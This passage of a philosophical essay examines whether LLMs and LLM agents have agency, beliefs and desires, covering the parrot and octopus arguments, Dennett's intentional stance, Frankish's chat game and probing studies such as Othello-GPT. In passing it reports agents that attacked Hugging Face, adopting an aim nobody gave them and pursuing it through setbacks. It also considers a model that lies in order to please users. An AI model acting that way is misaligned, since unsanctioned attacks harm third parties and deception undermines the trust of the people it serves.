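Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that no existing LLM system was an agent in this sense, though some had parts of what was needed. Coscientist, which used GPT-4 to plan and run chemistry experiments, could affect the real world, but it had four fixed tools and kept no memory between jobs. The characters in Smallville, a simulated town run by ChatGPT, remembered past events and changed their plans in response to new ones, such as an invitation to a Valentine's party. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil thought these characters could count as agents within the simulation but might not cope outside it. They proposed combining the two designs, and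 expected that a suitable system might exist by the time their paper came out.

That verdict may now be out of date. The agents that attacked Hugging Face learned from one another and adopted an aim nobody had given them. Their histories may have ended with their runs, but the model of agency doesn't require a history to last for any particular length of time. A man with severe amnesia may forget everything within minutes, but what he has for lunch is still up to him.

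Danielle Swanepoel sets a stricter threshold in her 2021 case against AI agency. According to van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, she holds that agents do things with intent, which requires mental states such as beliefs and desires. They object that her view also excludes most animals. Whether it does depends on what a belief is. If believing something requires being able to state it or reflect on it, cats have no beliefs, and Swanepoel has to deny that they are agents. If a cat believes there is a mouse behind the fridge because it represents one there and waits for it, cats qualify, but an LLM agent that represents a file as being in a certain folder and looks for it there might qualify too.

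### The parrot and the octopus

Another argument that LLMs lack beliefs or reasons begins with how developers train them. In 2021, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called LLMs "stochastic parrots" because, they argued, LLMs put together likely sequences of words without any connection to what the words mean. If that is all they do, an LLM agent that opens a folder has no reason for opening it.

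Bender and Alexander Koller had already argued for this with a thought experiment in 2020. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages well enough to take one person's place. Its small talk is convincing. Then the other person invents a catapult and starts to discuss it. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't connect the new messages to the things they describe, because it has never seen anything on the islands. They conclude that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone.

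In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) take no firm view on what the octopus could represent, but they deny that it is necessarily limited to the messages themselves. Scientists explain what they observe by forming hypotheses about things they can't observe, and the octopus could do the same with the messages. They cite a 2024 study by Shai and colleagues, who trained networks on sequences generated by hidden processes. The networks developed internal states whose geometry matched what an ideal observer would believe about the hidden process. This is evidence that a system can discover some of the structure behind sequences, though knowing what a catapult is would take much more. Goldstein and Levinstein add that the objection applies only to models that learn from text alone. Many models now take images as input, and Google's PaLM-E used a language model to control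 a robotic arm that could pick up a bag of crisps.

Their best reply to the parrot argument is that predicting text may require representing the world. A model that has to complete sentences in a physics textbook will do better if it represents some physics, so training for prediction can favour such representations. They also point out that people learn partly by picking up statistical patterns, and that LLMs can do tasks nobody trained them for. These two points are weaker, because the first shows only that learning patterns is compatible with understanding, and the second doesn't explain how the models do the new tasks. Their last reply, that researchers have found structured representations inside the networks, is stronger than these two because it is direct evidence of what the parrot argument seems to rule out.

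Defenders of the argument may say that they never denied this. According to Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, the parrot metaphor leaves room for learned internal structure. The metaphor concerns meaning, and it assumes that words get their meaning from what they refer to and what speakers intend. On some rival theories, a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, and an LLM is well placed to learn those relations.

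Whether an LLM means anything by its words is also a separate question from whether it has beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine someone who knows no French and reads French sentences aloud from a phonetic script. It is debatable whether she means anything by them, but she certainly has beliefs.

On the other hand, a system might understand language without acting. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) rejects the octopus test as an argument about understanding, but says a language model has no will or intent of its own because it responds only when someone prompts it. Goldstein and Levinstein think producing text can count as acting, since a person who could only type could still have beliefs and desires. But they leave open whether LLMs act. One of their main worries is that a small change in a prompt can greatly change what an LLM does, which makes it hard to see its outputs as serving a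 single goal.

### If it answers questions, it has a mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think that we should begin with what we can plainly see an LLM do, and leave theories of mind and details of the machinery for later. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. ChatGPT understands and answers questions, makes suggestions and corrects its mistakes.
2. Whatever reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and whatever knows something also believes it.
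3. Answering a question is an action, and whatever acts has intentions and therefore goals.
4. ChatGPT therefore has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals.

They extend this to desires and plans, and conclude that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent "on par with humans".

Cappelen and Dever accuse many sceptics of moving from "it is an X" to "it is *just* an X". For example, *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) says that a bare LLM doesn't "really" know anything because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Cappelen and Dever compare this reasoning to saying that a hundred-dollar bill isn't valuable because it is just linen and cotton. But the paper also makes a better point, that a simple question-answering program can't use the words "true" and "false" in all the ways we do. We often call a claim false after going to check it. An LLM agent can open a folder and check,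 so this difference is smaller than it was in 2022.

Cappelen and Dever also argue that an LLM's strange mistakes don't show that it lacks a mind. Small children give irrelevant answers and make things up, but nobody concludes that they have no thoughts.

A sceptic can resist the first premise, because "answer" has a weak and a strong sense. When someone rings the speaking clock to ask the time, it answers in the weak sense by producing the right words. It doesn't know the time, so the second premise is false if "answer" has the weak sense. In the strong sense, only something that understands a question can answer it. The second premise is then plausible, but the sceptic disputes whether ChatGPT answers questions in that sense.

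Cappelen and Dever reply that we can tell another person has understood us without a theory of the mind or a brain scan, and they ask why an LLM should be different. They also don't need each step of their argument to follow necessarily. It is enough that answering is strong evidence of belief, which only strong contrary evidence could outweigh.

How an LLM learns may be evidence of that kind. When a stranger on a train tells us where to change, we infer that she has a belief about it, because people's answers normally come from their beliefs. Developers train LLMs on text written by people with beliefs, so we would expect similar answers from an LLM even if it had no beliefs. Freire and colleagues similarly argue that better conversation may only strengthen the illusion that people experienced with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. An LLM could still have beliefs, but its answers are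 weaker evidence of them than a person's would be. Freire and colleagues also note that models become less accurate in long conversations, but this objection is less persuasive because people get muddled in long conversations too.

### Bodies, new evidence and pleasure

Other sceptics object that ChatGPT lacks something a mind needs. This objection assumes both that ChatGPT lacks the thing and that a mind needs it. Cappelen and Dever are willing to argue in reverse that if ChatGPT evidently answers questions, it has whatever answering requires, even if we had assumed it didn't. This won't persuade anyone who doesn't accept that ChatGPT answers questions, but Cappelen and Dever also discuss the supposedly missing features one by one.

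One objection to LLM agency is that LLMs have no body. Cappelen and Dever think the charitable versions of this objection are that ChatGPT isn't causally connected to the world, or that it can't revise its beliefs in light of evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein answer the first version by pointing out that cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing shapes the LLM's states. A historian's beliefs about Napoleon have a similarly indirect connection to him.

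As for revising beliefs, Cappelen and Dever observe that if ChatGPT names the wrong author for a book and a user corrects it, it changes its answer. But the philosopher Grace Helton argues that we must be able to give up our beliefs when there is strong evidence against them, because we ought to give them up and that requires being able to. Since an LLM's weights don't change after training, it might seem unable to do this. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that it can still learn within a conversation, for example by picking up a pattern from a few examples. They allow that Helton's argument might rule out beliefs stored in the weights, but not beliefs that the model forms while it is running. An LLM agent that finds a folder empty and looks in another seems to be revising a belief of this second kind.

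The last objection is that an LLM can't have desires because it can't feel pleasure or displeasure. Cappelen and Dever begin their reply by surveying views of what desires are, and the objection depends on which view is right. Robert Stalnaker, whom Goldstein and Levinstein quote, says that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. His definition doesn't require pleasure. Nor does a desire always need pleasure in practice, since a severely depressed man may enjoy nothing and still want to get his daughter to school on time. The sceptic could insist that he must at least be *capable* of pleasure, but would have to explain why the capacity matters when he isn't exercising it.

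### Animals, infants and consciousness

Each of these arguments sets a condition for agency, or for the beliefs and desires that agency may require. Symons and Abumusab's objection to demanding tests applies to any condition that cats or babies fail. The table shows whether cats or babies fail each condition, and whether the condition requires consciousness.

| Reason for denying agency | Would it exclude animals or infants? | Does consciousness do separate work? |
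|---|---|---|
| It understands nothing (Searle) | No, because they have brains | Yes, on Searle's later view |
| It can't say from its own knowledge why it acts (Anscombe) | Yes, unless we may answer for them | Only as an added condition |
| It has no beliefs or desires (Swanepoel) | Yes, if beliefs require language or reflection | Only if beliefs must be conscious |
| Nothing is up to it (the threshold model) | It admits higher animals and excludes single-celled organisms; newborns have little history and are a hard case | No |
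| It only continues text (parrot and octopus) | Yes, if an agent must grasp the meaning of words | No |
| It feels no pleasure | No, assuming that they do | Yes, if pleasure must be conscious |

Searle later held that a state can be about something in its own right only if it is the kind of state that could become conscious. Zhang and Varshney give consciousness an even larger role. If an LLM agent could always say why it had done something, and tests confirmed that those reasons had led it to act, they would still call this a simulation because no conscious being was giving the reasons.

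Most experts would agree that present AI systems aren't conscious. Freire and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which about 82 per cent of philosophers rejected or leaned against the view that the AI systems of the time were conscious, and about 3 per cent accepted or leaned towards it. In a later survey, the median AI researcher gave a 1 per cent chance that AI systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, but a 25 per cent chance that they would exist by 2034. There is no generally accepted theory of consciousness to settle the matter.

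It is less clear that having reasons requires consciousness. Cappelen and Dever leave consciousness out of their book, partly because researchers study belief and planning in animals without first deciding which animals are conscious. People also do things for reasons they aren't conscious of at the time. A driver absorbed in conversation may brake at a red light without noticing that she did, and we would still say she braked because the light was red. But she is conscious and could have noticed, so we can't tell from her case whether something that was never conscious could have reasons.

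## If a system is best predicted by its beliefs and desires, does it have them?

Dennett thought that a system really has certain beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it does by assuming that it has them. Philosophers call this view interpretationism. For example, passengers can predict that a driver will brake at a red light without knowing anything about her brain, because they assume that she can see the light and doesn't want to crash. If interpretationism is right, we could find out whether an AI system has beliefs without settling what understanding is or what goes on inside the network.

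### Three ways to predict a chess program

Dennett describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. A player taking the physical stance would use the laws of physics to calculate how electricity will flow through the computer's circuits, which nobody could do before the game ended. The design stance is easier. It assumes that the computer will work as its designers intended, so someone who has the program can follow its instructions to find the move. A player taking the intentional stance ignores the instructions and treats the computer as a rational opponent that knows the rules and wants to win. She expects the computer to capture her queen if she leaves it undefended.

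Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, explains how to choose which beliefs and desires to ascribe. We give a system the ones it ought to have, considering its needs, its history and what it can perceive, and then predict that it will do what is rational given them. A thirsty animal that can see a pool ought to want a drink and to believe that there is water there. We expect it to walk to the pool, unless it also believes that a predator is waiting. We can't predict from this how fast it will walk or which path it will take.

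A chess player might see all this as a convenient way of talking. In an early passage quoted in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), Dennett said that we can decide on practical grounds whether a computer is an "intentional system", without settling whether it *really* has beliefs. He later made the stronger claim that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is by definition an intentional system, and that an intentional system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

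Successfully predicting a system by its beliefs and desires doesn't always show that it has them. We could predict that an apple will fall by saying that it wants to reach the ground. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give three criteria for a good explanation of this kind. It should be accurate, it should make predictions in many situations that we can specify in advance, and its predictions should be easy to work out. The apple's desire fails the second criterion, because we can't tell when the apple wants to fall except by watching it fall. A friend's desire for coffee does much better, because we can use it to predict that she will go to the café, that she won't want another cup after drinking several, and that she may want one again tomorrow. Atomic physics would be more accurate, but nobody could use it to work out when she will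 want coffee.

By these criteria, people can be wrong about whether something has beliefs. Someone who chatted with ELIZA for an hour might feel sure it had beliefs. But ELIZA worked by looking up stock replies, and anyone who knew this could predict more of what it did, including its mistakes. Lederman and Mahowald say interpretationists would therefore deny that ELIZA had beliefs.

Dennett also denied that beliefs exist only in the mind of the observer. He imagined a Martian who can predict human affairs from physics alone, and an Earthling who predicts them from people's beliefs and desires. Suppose a man promises to bring a bottle of wine home by seven. He may walk or take the bus and buy red or white, but the Earthling expects him to arrive with a bottle. The Martian can calculate every step of each route but can't see why they all end the same way. In a passage quoted in Lancaster University's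 *The intentional stance*, Dennett says the Earthling's success would seem "marvelous and inexplicable" to anyone who lacked the intentional strategy. He thought the Earthling had noticed a real pattern that the Martian had missed.

### Evidence of agency

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, keeps Dennett's method but treats our success in explaining a system as an agent as *evidence* that it is one. For Dennett, being an intentional agent just is being a system that we can explain well in this way, which List thinks makes agency depend too much on interpreters. A driving licence is similarly good evidence that someone can drive, but it isn't what makes them able to. List also compares agency to gravity, which physicists have good reason to believe in because it explains so much, but which would exist even if nobody had used it to explain anything.

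List defines an intentional agent as something that can pursue goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. His argument is roughly this:

1. If treating a system as an intentional agent explains its behaviour well, and especially if we can't explain it adequately in any other way, this is evidence that the system is an intentional agent.
2. Treating some AI systems as intentional agents does explain their behaviour in this way.
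3. We therefore have evidence that these systems are intentional agents.

One might object that an AI system is only an algorithm, so talk of its beliefs can't be literally true. List replies that we can describe the same thing truly at several levels. At one level a computer is electricity flowing through microchips, but no software engineer could work without also describing it as running applications. A voter is a mass of cells, but to explain her vote we mention what she thinks and wants. This is a good reply to the objection. It shows that a low-level description doesn't rule out beliefs, though the second premise still has to give us a reason to ascribe them. (List adds that an AI system has free will if we can best explain it as an intentional agent that chooses between alternatives and whose beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does.)

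The comparison with gravity also shows how the argument could fail. Sailors can predict the positions of the stars very accurately by imagining them fixed to a sphere that turns around the Earth. This isn't evidence that the sphere exists, because the Earth's rotation explains why the method works. Similarly, an LLM might so often behave as if it has beliefs because it learned from text written by people who have them. List cites Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who reply, as others do to the parrot argument, that accurate beliefs may help a model predict text. If so, training may have produced the behaviour by giving the model beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann regard whether this has happened as a largely empirical question.

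List and Dennett would respond differently if engineers found that a chatbot consisted of an enormous table with a stored reply to every possible conversation. List could say that the evidence for its beliefs had been misleading. Dennett would find that harder to say, because the table would be too large for anyone to search and so wouldn't help predict the chatbot, while the intentional stance would work as well as before.

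Unlike List, Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, treats agency as a feature of our models. A slime mould has no brain, but it can find the shortest route through a maze to food. A control theorist can model it as a set of feedback loops, and a developmental biologist can model it as parts of an organism pursuing goals together. Hallgren thinks that each model compresses the behaviour in a way that suits certain predictions, and that none reveals an inherent property called agency. List could accept that many models are useful and still ask why the ones that mention goals succeed.

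### Who is Marion Starlight?

People who deny that LLMs have beliefs need another way to explain what LLMs do. The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls LLMs a "cultural technology", like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have already said. Barandiaran and Almendros's "library-that-talks" is a similar idea. Lederman and Mahowald develop Gopnik's view to see how much it can explain. On their version, LLMs have no beliefs, desires or intentions, so any meaning in LLM output must come from human writing.

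Copying can preserve meaning without anyone intending it. If the wind blows a page about Shakespeare into a faulty photocopier, the name on the copy still refers to the poet, because a chain of causes connects it to an author who used the name for him. But LLMs also produce sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the library view can explain these too. They imagine a simple program that replaces the name in a sentence with another. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might output "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but clearly means something.

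A program that picked words at random might print the same sentence by luck. Lederman and Mahowald think that sentence would mean nothing as a whole, like sand that the wind has blown into the shape of words. The name-swapping program is different because it reliably preserves the structure of sentences that people wrote. They suggest that an LLM preserves intelligibility, since it produces understandable text when trained on understandable text and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. Its new sentences can therefore inherit their meaning from the sentences it was trained on, even when it gets the facts wrong.

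New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to choose a historical figure, invent a name for the person and describe their life. It described "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But the model was asked to invent the name, so if it succeeded, no one had used that name for him in the training text, and no chain of earlier uses connects it to him. Lederman and Mahowald think an LLM could also draw a new picture out of keyboard characters, name its parts, which wouldn't have existed before, and describe the picture using those names.

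On a standard theory, which Lederman and Mahowald take from Saul Kripke, a new name refers to a particular thing because the person who invented it intended to use it for that thing. If GPT-4 intended to use "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, the theory explains its new name in the same way. Anyone who thinks that LLMs have intentions can say this, but interpretationists can defend it more easily. On their view, a model has intentions if ascribing them explains enough of its behaviour, so they don't have to find an intention in the network or show that the model is conscious.

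Lederman and Mahowald think there is a case that such a system has beliefs and desires. If we tell an LLM that Lu is a professor of French history, it may say that Lu does research, teaches students and reads French. We could have predicted this by assuming that it believes what we told it and knows roughly what professors do. This can work even when the LLM makes something up. If it says without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will say Lu's office is in Cambridge.

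A defender of the library view could look for the missing intention in one of the people involved. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

- **The people who rated the model's answers in training.** But models without this training could probably invent names too.
- **The developers.** A thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, because its makers intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. But one team might build an LLM to measure how probable sentences are, and another might build the same LLM to chat. It would be odd if only the second team's model produced meaningful names.
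- **The person who wrote the prompt.** But a random text generator could produce the same prompt by chance.
- **The reader.** But suppose a species of frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" on nights before it rained. We could learn about the weather from the frog, though its croak wouldn't mean "rain" as our word does.

They find the last of these the most promising but think it needs more work. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, prefers to appeal to the intention behind a model's design. He argues that the names an LLM uses aren't connected to chains of human communication, but that its outputs can still have meaning and be true or false.

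The reply about prompts seems the least convincing of the four. In the experiment, somebody did ask for a new name, and her request seems enough to attach the name to whoever the text describes. Lederman and Mahowald's reply depends on the claim that "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre if the prompt had arisen by chance and nobody had wanted an answer. A defender of the library view could deny this. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with the idea that such names mean nothing, and they claim only that the problem provides some evidence that LLMs have beliefs, desires and intentions.

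### Does a thermostat have beliefs?

Interpretationism may ascribe beliefs to too many things. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives the example of a thermostat that, described from the intentional stance, closed its switch at noon because it wanted the temperature to be 65 degrees and perceived that it was lower. This describes the thermostat's behaviour correctly, but few people would conclude that the thermostat has a mind.

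Dennett accepts that it can be useful to treat a thermostat as a very simple intentional system. But as Frankish explains, Dennett also applies a principle of parsimony, under which we shouldn't ascribe more specific beliefs than our predictions require. A thermostat can't distinguish a room from anything else that gets warm, so it doesn't believe that the *room* is too hot, only that "the something is too something". The principle also says we shouldn't take the intentional stance at all unless it gives us predictions we couldn't feasibly get another way. This second requirement seems to exclude the thermostat altogether, because a description of its switch and sensor predicts everything it does.

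*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives a reason for attributing beliefs and desires to animals but not to thermostats. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers all of these cases and only these. The cases are alike in that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A thermostat's behaviour is less varied, so a single mechanical explanation covers it, and attributing beliefs to the thermostat explains nothing more.

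List similarly says that we should treat a system as making choices only if this is clearly better than the alternatives. He concludes that neither thermostats nor chess computers qualify. We could describe a chess computer without mentioning choices, as a rule that takes each position on the board to the next one. But the next position is whichever one scores highest on the program's measure of a good move, and List admits in a footnote that if we have to mention this measure, we may not have got rid of choice. His conclusion is therefore easier to accept for thermostats than for chess computers.

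Any such boundary will be vague. *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) argues that concepts like belief are meaningful only within approximate theories, and that we destroy them unfairly if we demand a definition that settles every conceivable case. The word "mountain" is useful even though nobody can say exactly how big a hill has to be to count as one.

In any case, LLMs are much more like animals than thermostats in this respect. Early language models counted how often short sequences of words occurred, and as Lederman and Mahowald point out, people could easily see why such a model had produced a particular word. No one can do this by hand for a model with billions of weights. Research into how LLMs work is making progress, but Lederman and Mahowald expect its explanations to help with everyday prediction about as little as neuroscience helps us predict what a friend will order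 at a restaurant. If they are right, a defender of the cautious position can't dismiss LLMs on the grounds that thermostats would qualify too.

### Answers that change with the question

An LLM may be too inconsistent for the intentional stance to work, since its answers can change a lot with the wording of the prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein think this may be the most serious threat to the idea that LLMs have beliefs and desires. On an interpretationist view, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and if its actions are erratic, they may not promote any goals.

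Goldstein and Levinstein look for signs of stable goals in a 2024 study by Mei and colleagues, who had OpenAI's models play games that economists use to study people. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. After playing the second role, ChatGPT-3 tended to make higher offers in the first. ChatGPT-4's offers didn't change, but after making offers, it tended to ask for less in the second role. Goldstein and Levinstein think this suggests that LLMs can use game theory to deal with other players.

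The models seem to adjust their strategy after seeing the game from the other side. But the earlier round may just have put generous-sounding text into the models' input, which made further generous text more likely. Experimenters could test this by rewording the instructions and seeing whether the strategy stays the same.

Agents that write software provide better evidence. They divide a large job into parts, edit several files, run tests and try something else when the tests fail. An interpretationist can naturally say that such an agent believes there is a bug in a certain file, wants the program to work, and intends to fix the bug first. Goldstein and Levinstein mention three complications:

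- Users set the agent's goals.
- Each session starts from a blank slate, so the agent doesn't build up a lasting set of beliefs.
- As Raphaël Millière argues, the training that makes models well behaved produces only shallow tendencies, which depend on the prompt. The agent's behaviour may therefore come from a patchwork of competing influences and not from a coherent set of desires.

An interpretationist needn't worry much about the first two. We can predict what a taxi driver will do from her desire to reach the station, even though her passenger chose the destination and she will have forgotten the trip by next week. The third is more serious because it concerns the behaviour itself. If competing influences make the agent's behaviour erratic, we can't predict what it will do by ascribing a desire to it.

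Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies to the problem of inconsistency. One is that each conversation involves a different agent. The one that plays chess with you on Tuesday wants to win and has no interest in the poem that Monday's agent was writing. This fits the evidence quite well, though it implies that an agent can come into existence when someone opens a new chat window. The other reply is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to different people because it doesn't always say what it believes. (A prompt can also give the model a character to play, and the character's opinions needn't be the model's.)

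If the second reply lets us call any awkward answer a lie, no answer could count against the claim that the model has a certain belief. We could then identify the model's desires only after it had acted, just as we can identify the apple's only after it has fallen. To avoid this, we would have to say in advance when the model will lie. For instance, if it wants to please, it should agree with each of two users who hold opposite opinions, and stop agreeing if they make clear that they want objections.

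Some inconsistency is compatible with having beliefs. People are more willing to have an operation if the surgeon says that 90 per cent of patients survive than if she says that 10 per cent die, and we don't conclude that they have no beliefs about the operation. Whether inconsistency counts against having beliefs depends on how common and how deep it is. The Hugging Face agents pursued their aim through many setbacks, which suggests considerable stability within a run, but they were all working on the same kind of test. Goldstein and Levinstein call the present data inconclusive, because we don't know enough about how well LLMs' plans hold up across different prompts.

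### What did ChatGPT want?

Even perfectly consistent behaviour may fit more than one combination of belief and desire. A woman who carries an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sunshine and want shade. Frankish asks which combination we should ascribe to an LLM when it answers a question.

He asked ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, where the novelist Balzac got married. It answered that he married in Berdychiv, Ukraine. It also said that Balzac wasn't in Rome on his wedding day and that his bride was in Berdychiv too. Finally Frankish asked where Sally should go if Balzac is her favourite author and she wants to visit the town where he married, and ChatGPT told him Berdychiv. He thinks we could have predicted these answers only by assuming that it believed Balzac married there. (In another trial, it said that he married in Paris.)

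Ascribing a belief to ChatGPT doesn't yet explain why it answers. A person answering Frankish's questions would probably want to inform or help him, but he denies that an LLM has any such desire. Under the intentional strategy, we ascribe the desires a system ought to have given its needs, and an LLM has no needs that informing people could satisfy. Frankish compares it to a chess computer, which doesn't play for the thrill of competition or to pass the time. The simplest desire we can ascribe to the computer is to play chess. Similarly, he suggests, an LLM wants only to play the "chat game", in which a player receives text from an unknown source and must reply cooperatively by the standards of human conversation. He calls the LLM "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt" because it has many beliefs but only one basic desire.

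Frankish considers other interpretations as well. The table shows how each would explain ChatGPT's first answer.

| What ChatGPT might want | What it would believe | Frankish's view |
|---|---|---|
| To inform the user | Balzac married in Berdychiv | Rejects it, because an LLM has no needs that this would serve |
| To play the chat game | Balzac married in Berdychiv, and saying so is a good move | Accepts it as the simplest interpretation that predicts the answers |
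| To play the chat game | The *sentence* "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" helps to make good moves | Suspects that it is the previous interpretation in other words |
| To predict the next word | A mass of detailed facts about which words follow which | Allows it, but thinks it has little predictive value |

Frankish's argument from needs is weaker than his argument from simplicity. A chess computer has no needs either, yet he gives it a desire to play chess because that is the simplest desire that makes sense of its moves. So a lack of needs alone can't rule out a desire to help. Frankish can answer that the desire to play the chat game already predicts everything an LLM says, so a desire to help is unnecessary. But the two desires sometimes predict different things. If a user asks for help with a business plan that is sure to fail, a player of the chat game only has to sound cooperative,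 while someone who wanted to help would try to make sure the user noticed the problem.

The chat-game account is less plausible for LLM agents. Frankish says that we ascribe more desires to people than to LLMs because what people say is connected with so much else they do. Besides conversing, an LLM agent opens folders, edits files and runs programs, and the Hugging Face attack was not a cooperative reply to anyone. Stretching the chat game to cover these activities would make it little more than a name for whatever the agent was doing.

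A model's actions also give us a reason to doubt that its beliefs are only about sentences. Suppose an agent says that the sales figures are in the blue folder, opens that folder, finds it empty, and then looks in the red one. To predict which command it will consider a good move, we have to ask where it thinks the figures are. So even if we said that it believed first one command and then the other to be a good move, we would still be relying on a belief about the figures.

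If two interpretations predict the same behaviour equally well, Dennett and Frankish can say that both describe one pattern in different words. List can't say this so easily, because he thinks that an agent's beliefs and desires are real features of it and that successful prediction is only evidence of them. Since the system's outputs fit both interpretations, he would have to look at the states inside the system to find out which is true.

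## What must an inner state do to count as a belief acted on?

List can look inside a system for its beliefs only if he knows what would count as one. A running network contains so many numbers that some will correlate with almost anything, so a correlation can't be enough. Most philosophers explain belief partly by what it leads the believer to do. Robert Stalnaker did this in 1984 by defining belief and desire together.

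### Belief and desire as a pair

Goldstein and Levinstein quote Stalnaker's definitions of desire and belief, each of which depends on the other. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief, along with one's others, were true. If the coffee drinker believes that the coffee is in the cupboard, for example, she is disposed to do things that would get her coffee if it were there, such as opening the cupboard.

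The definition explains belief and desire in terms of each other, so the same behaviour can fit different combinations of the two, as with the woman and her umbrella. Watching more of what a person does rules out some combinations but never leaves only one. Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that we can make any behaviour look rational by ascribing strange enough beliefs and preferences. The woman at the cupboard might hate coffee and think that opening the door will make it vanish. To address this, Wilder compares her with a rational agent and asks what she ought to believe in her circumstances. She put the coffee in the cupboard herself, so she ought to believe that it is there.

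With people, we can also offer bets. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes the usual method. We let someone choose between a dollar if it rains tomorrow and a dollar if it snows. She wants the dollar equally in either case, so her choice shows which she thinks is more likely. To find out how confident she is, we ask her for a probability *x* that it will rain, and pay her 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it does and 1 − *x*² dollars if it doesn't. Her expected payment is highest when she reports the probability she really believes. If she thinks rain is 70 per cent likely, for example, she can expect 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79 dollars by saying 0.7, but only 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70 dollars by claiming to be certain of rain.

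Herrmann and Levinstein think this won't work on an LLM, because it can't receive the money and we have no reason to think it would care about it. They also thought that LLMs did too little for anyone to infer their beliefs from behaviour alone, though this is less true of LLM agents. But researchers can read and change every activation in a network. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal representation of truth, which is a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false, or as more or less probable, and whose marks help determine what the model outputs.

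### Four standards

They give four standards for deciding whether an internal state is enough like a belief. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy:** the state mostly marks true sentences as true, on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** the marks are logically consistent, don't change when someone rephrases a sentence, and extend to sentences built with "and", "or" and "not".
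- **Uniformity:** the model marks truth in the same way whether the subject is cities, numbers or people.
- **Use:** the model tends to use the marks as one would use beliefs in working out what to output.

Accuracy is on the list because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model succeeds. This requirement may seem too strict, since a person deceived by a clever liar still has beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that philosophers might prefer to require only that beliefs be *reasonable*, but truth is easier to check.

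Accuracy isn't enough to show that a probe detects truth, though, because researchers have to test probes on settled facts, such as the capitals of countries. True statements about such facts also tend to be easy to verify online and believed by most Westerners, so a probe might detect one of those properties instead. Herrmann and Levinstein had already found a cruder failure, in which some probes that seemed to detect truth with over 80 per cent accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when the test included sentences with "not" in them.

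Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model confident that the number is even should doubt that it is odd. Coherence isn't enough for belief either, because a good detective novel is coherent and readers don't believe the story.

Uniformity mainly helps investigators, because it would let them train a probe on sentences about cities and then use it to find out what a model believes about a job applicant. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement. They accept that a model could track the truth in different ways for different subjects and still have beliefs in some sense. That seems right, since if neuroscientists found that the brain stored beliefs about places and beliefs about people differently, we wouldn't conclude that people had only one of the two kinds.

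Use matters most in deciding whether a system acts on a belief, because a state in a network could be accurate, coherent and uniform without affecting what the system does. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest testing for use by changing the state. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain because it will keep them dry. An experimenter then edits the activations so that the model marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, this is evidence that it was using the state.

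### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known example of such an edit comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the trapped discs to their own colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or any information about the board. They chose Othello because it has far too many possible games for a model to memorise. Othello-GPT learned to predict legal moves, and it did equally well on games whose opening move they had left out of its training.

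They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the probes were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models and reported up to 99 per cent accuracy with a method that needed no labelled examples.

This shows that the activations contain enough information to work out the board, but not that the model works it out. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that a probe might recover the list of moves from the activations, learn the rules during its own training, and reconstruct the board itself. Similarly, a detective can tell from the mud on a man's boots which field he crossed, even if the man didn't know where he was. Or perhaps the model does keep track of the board, but the probe reads the position from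 activations the model doesn't use.

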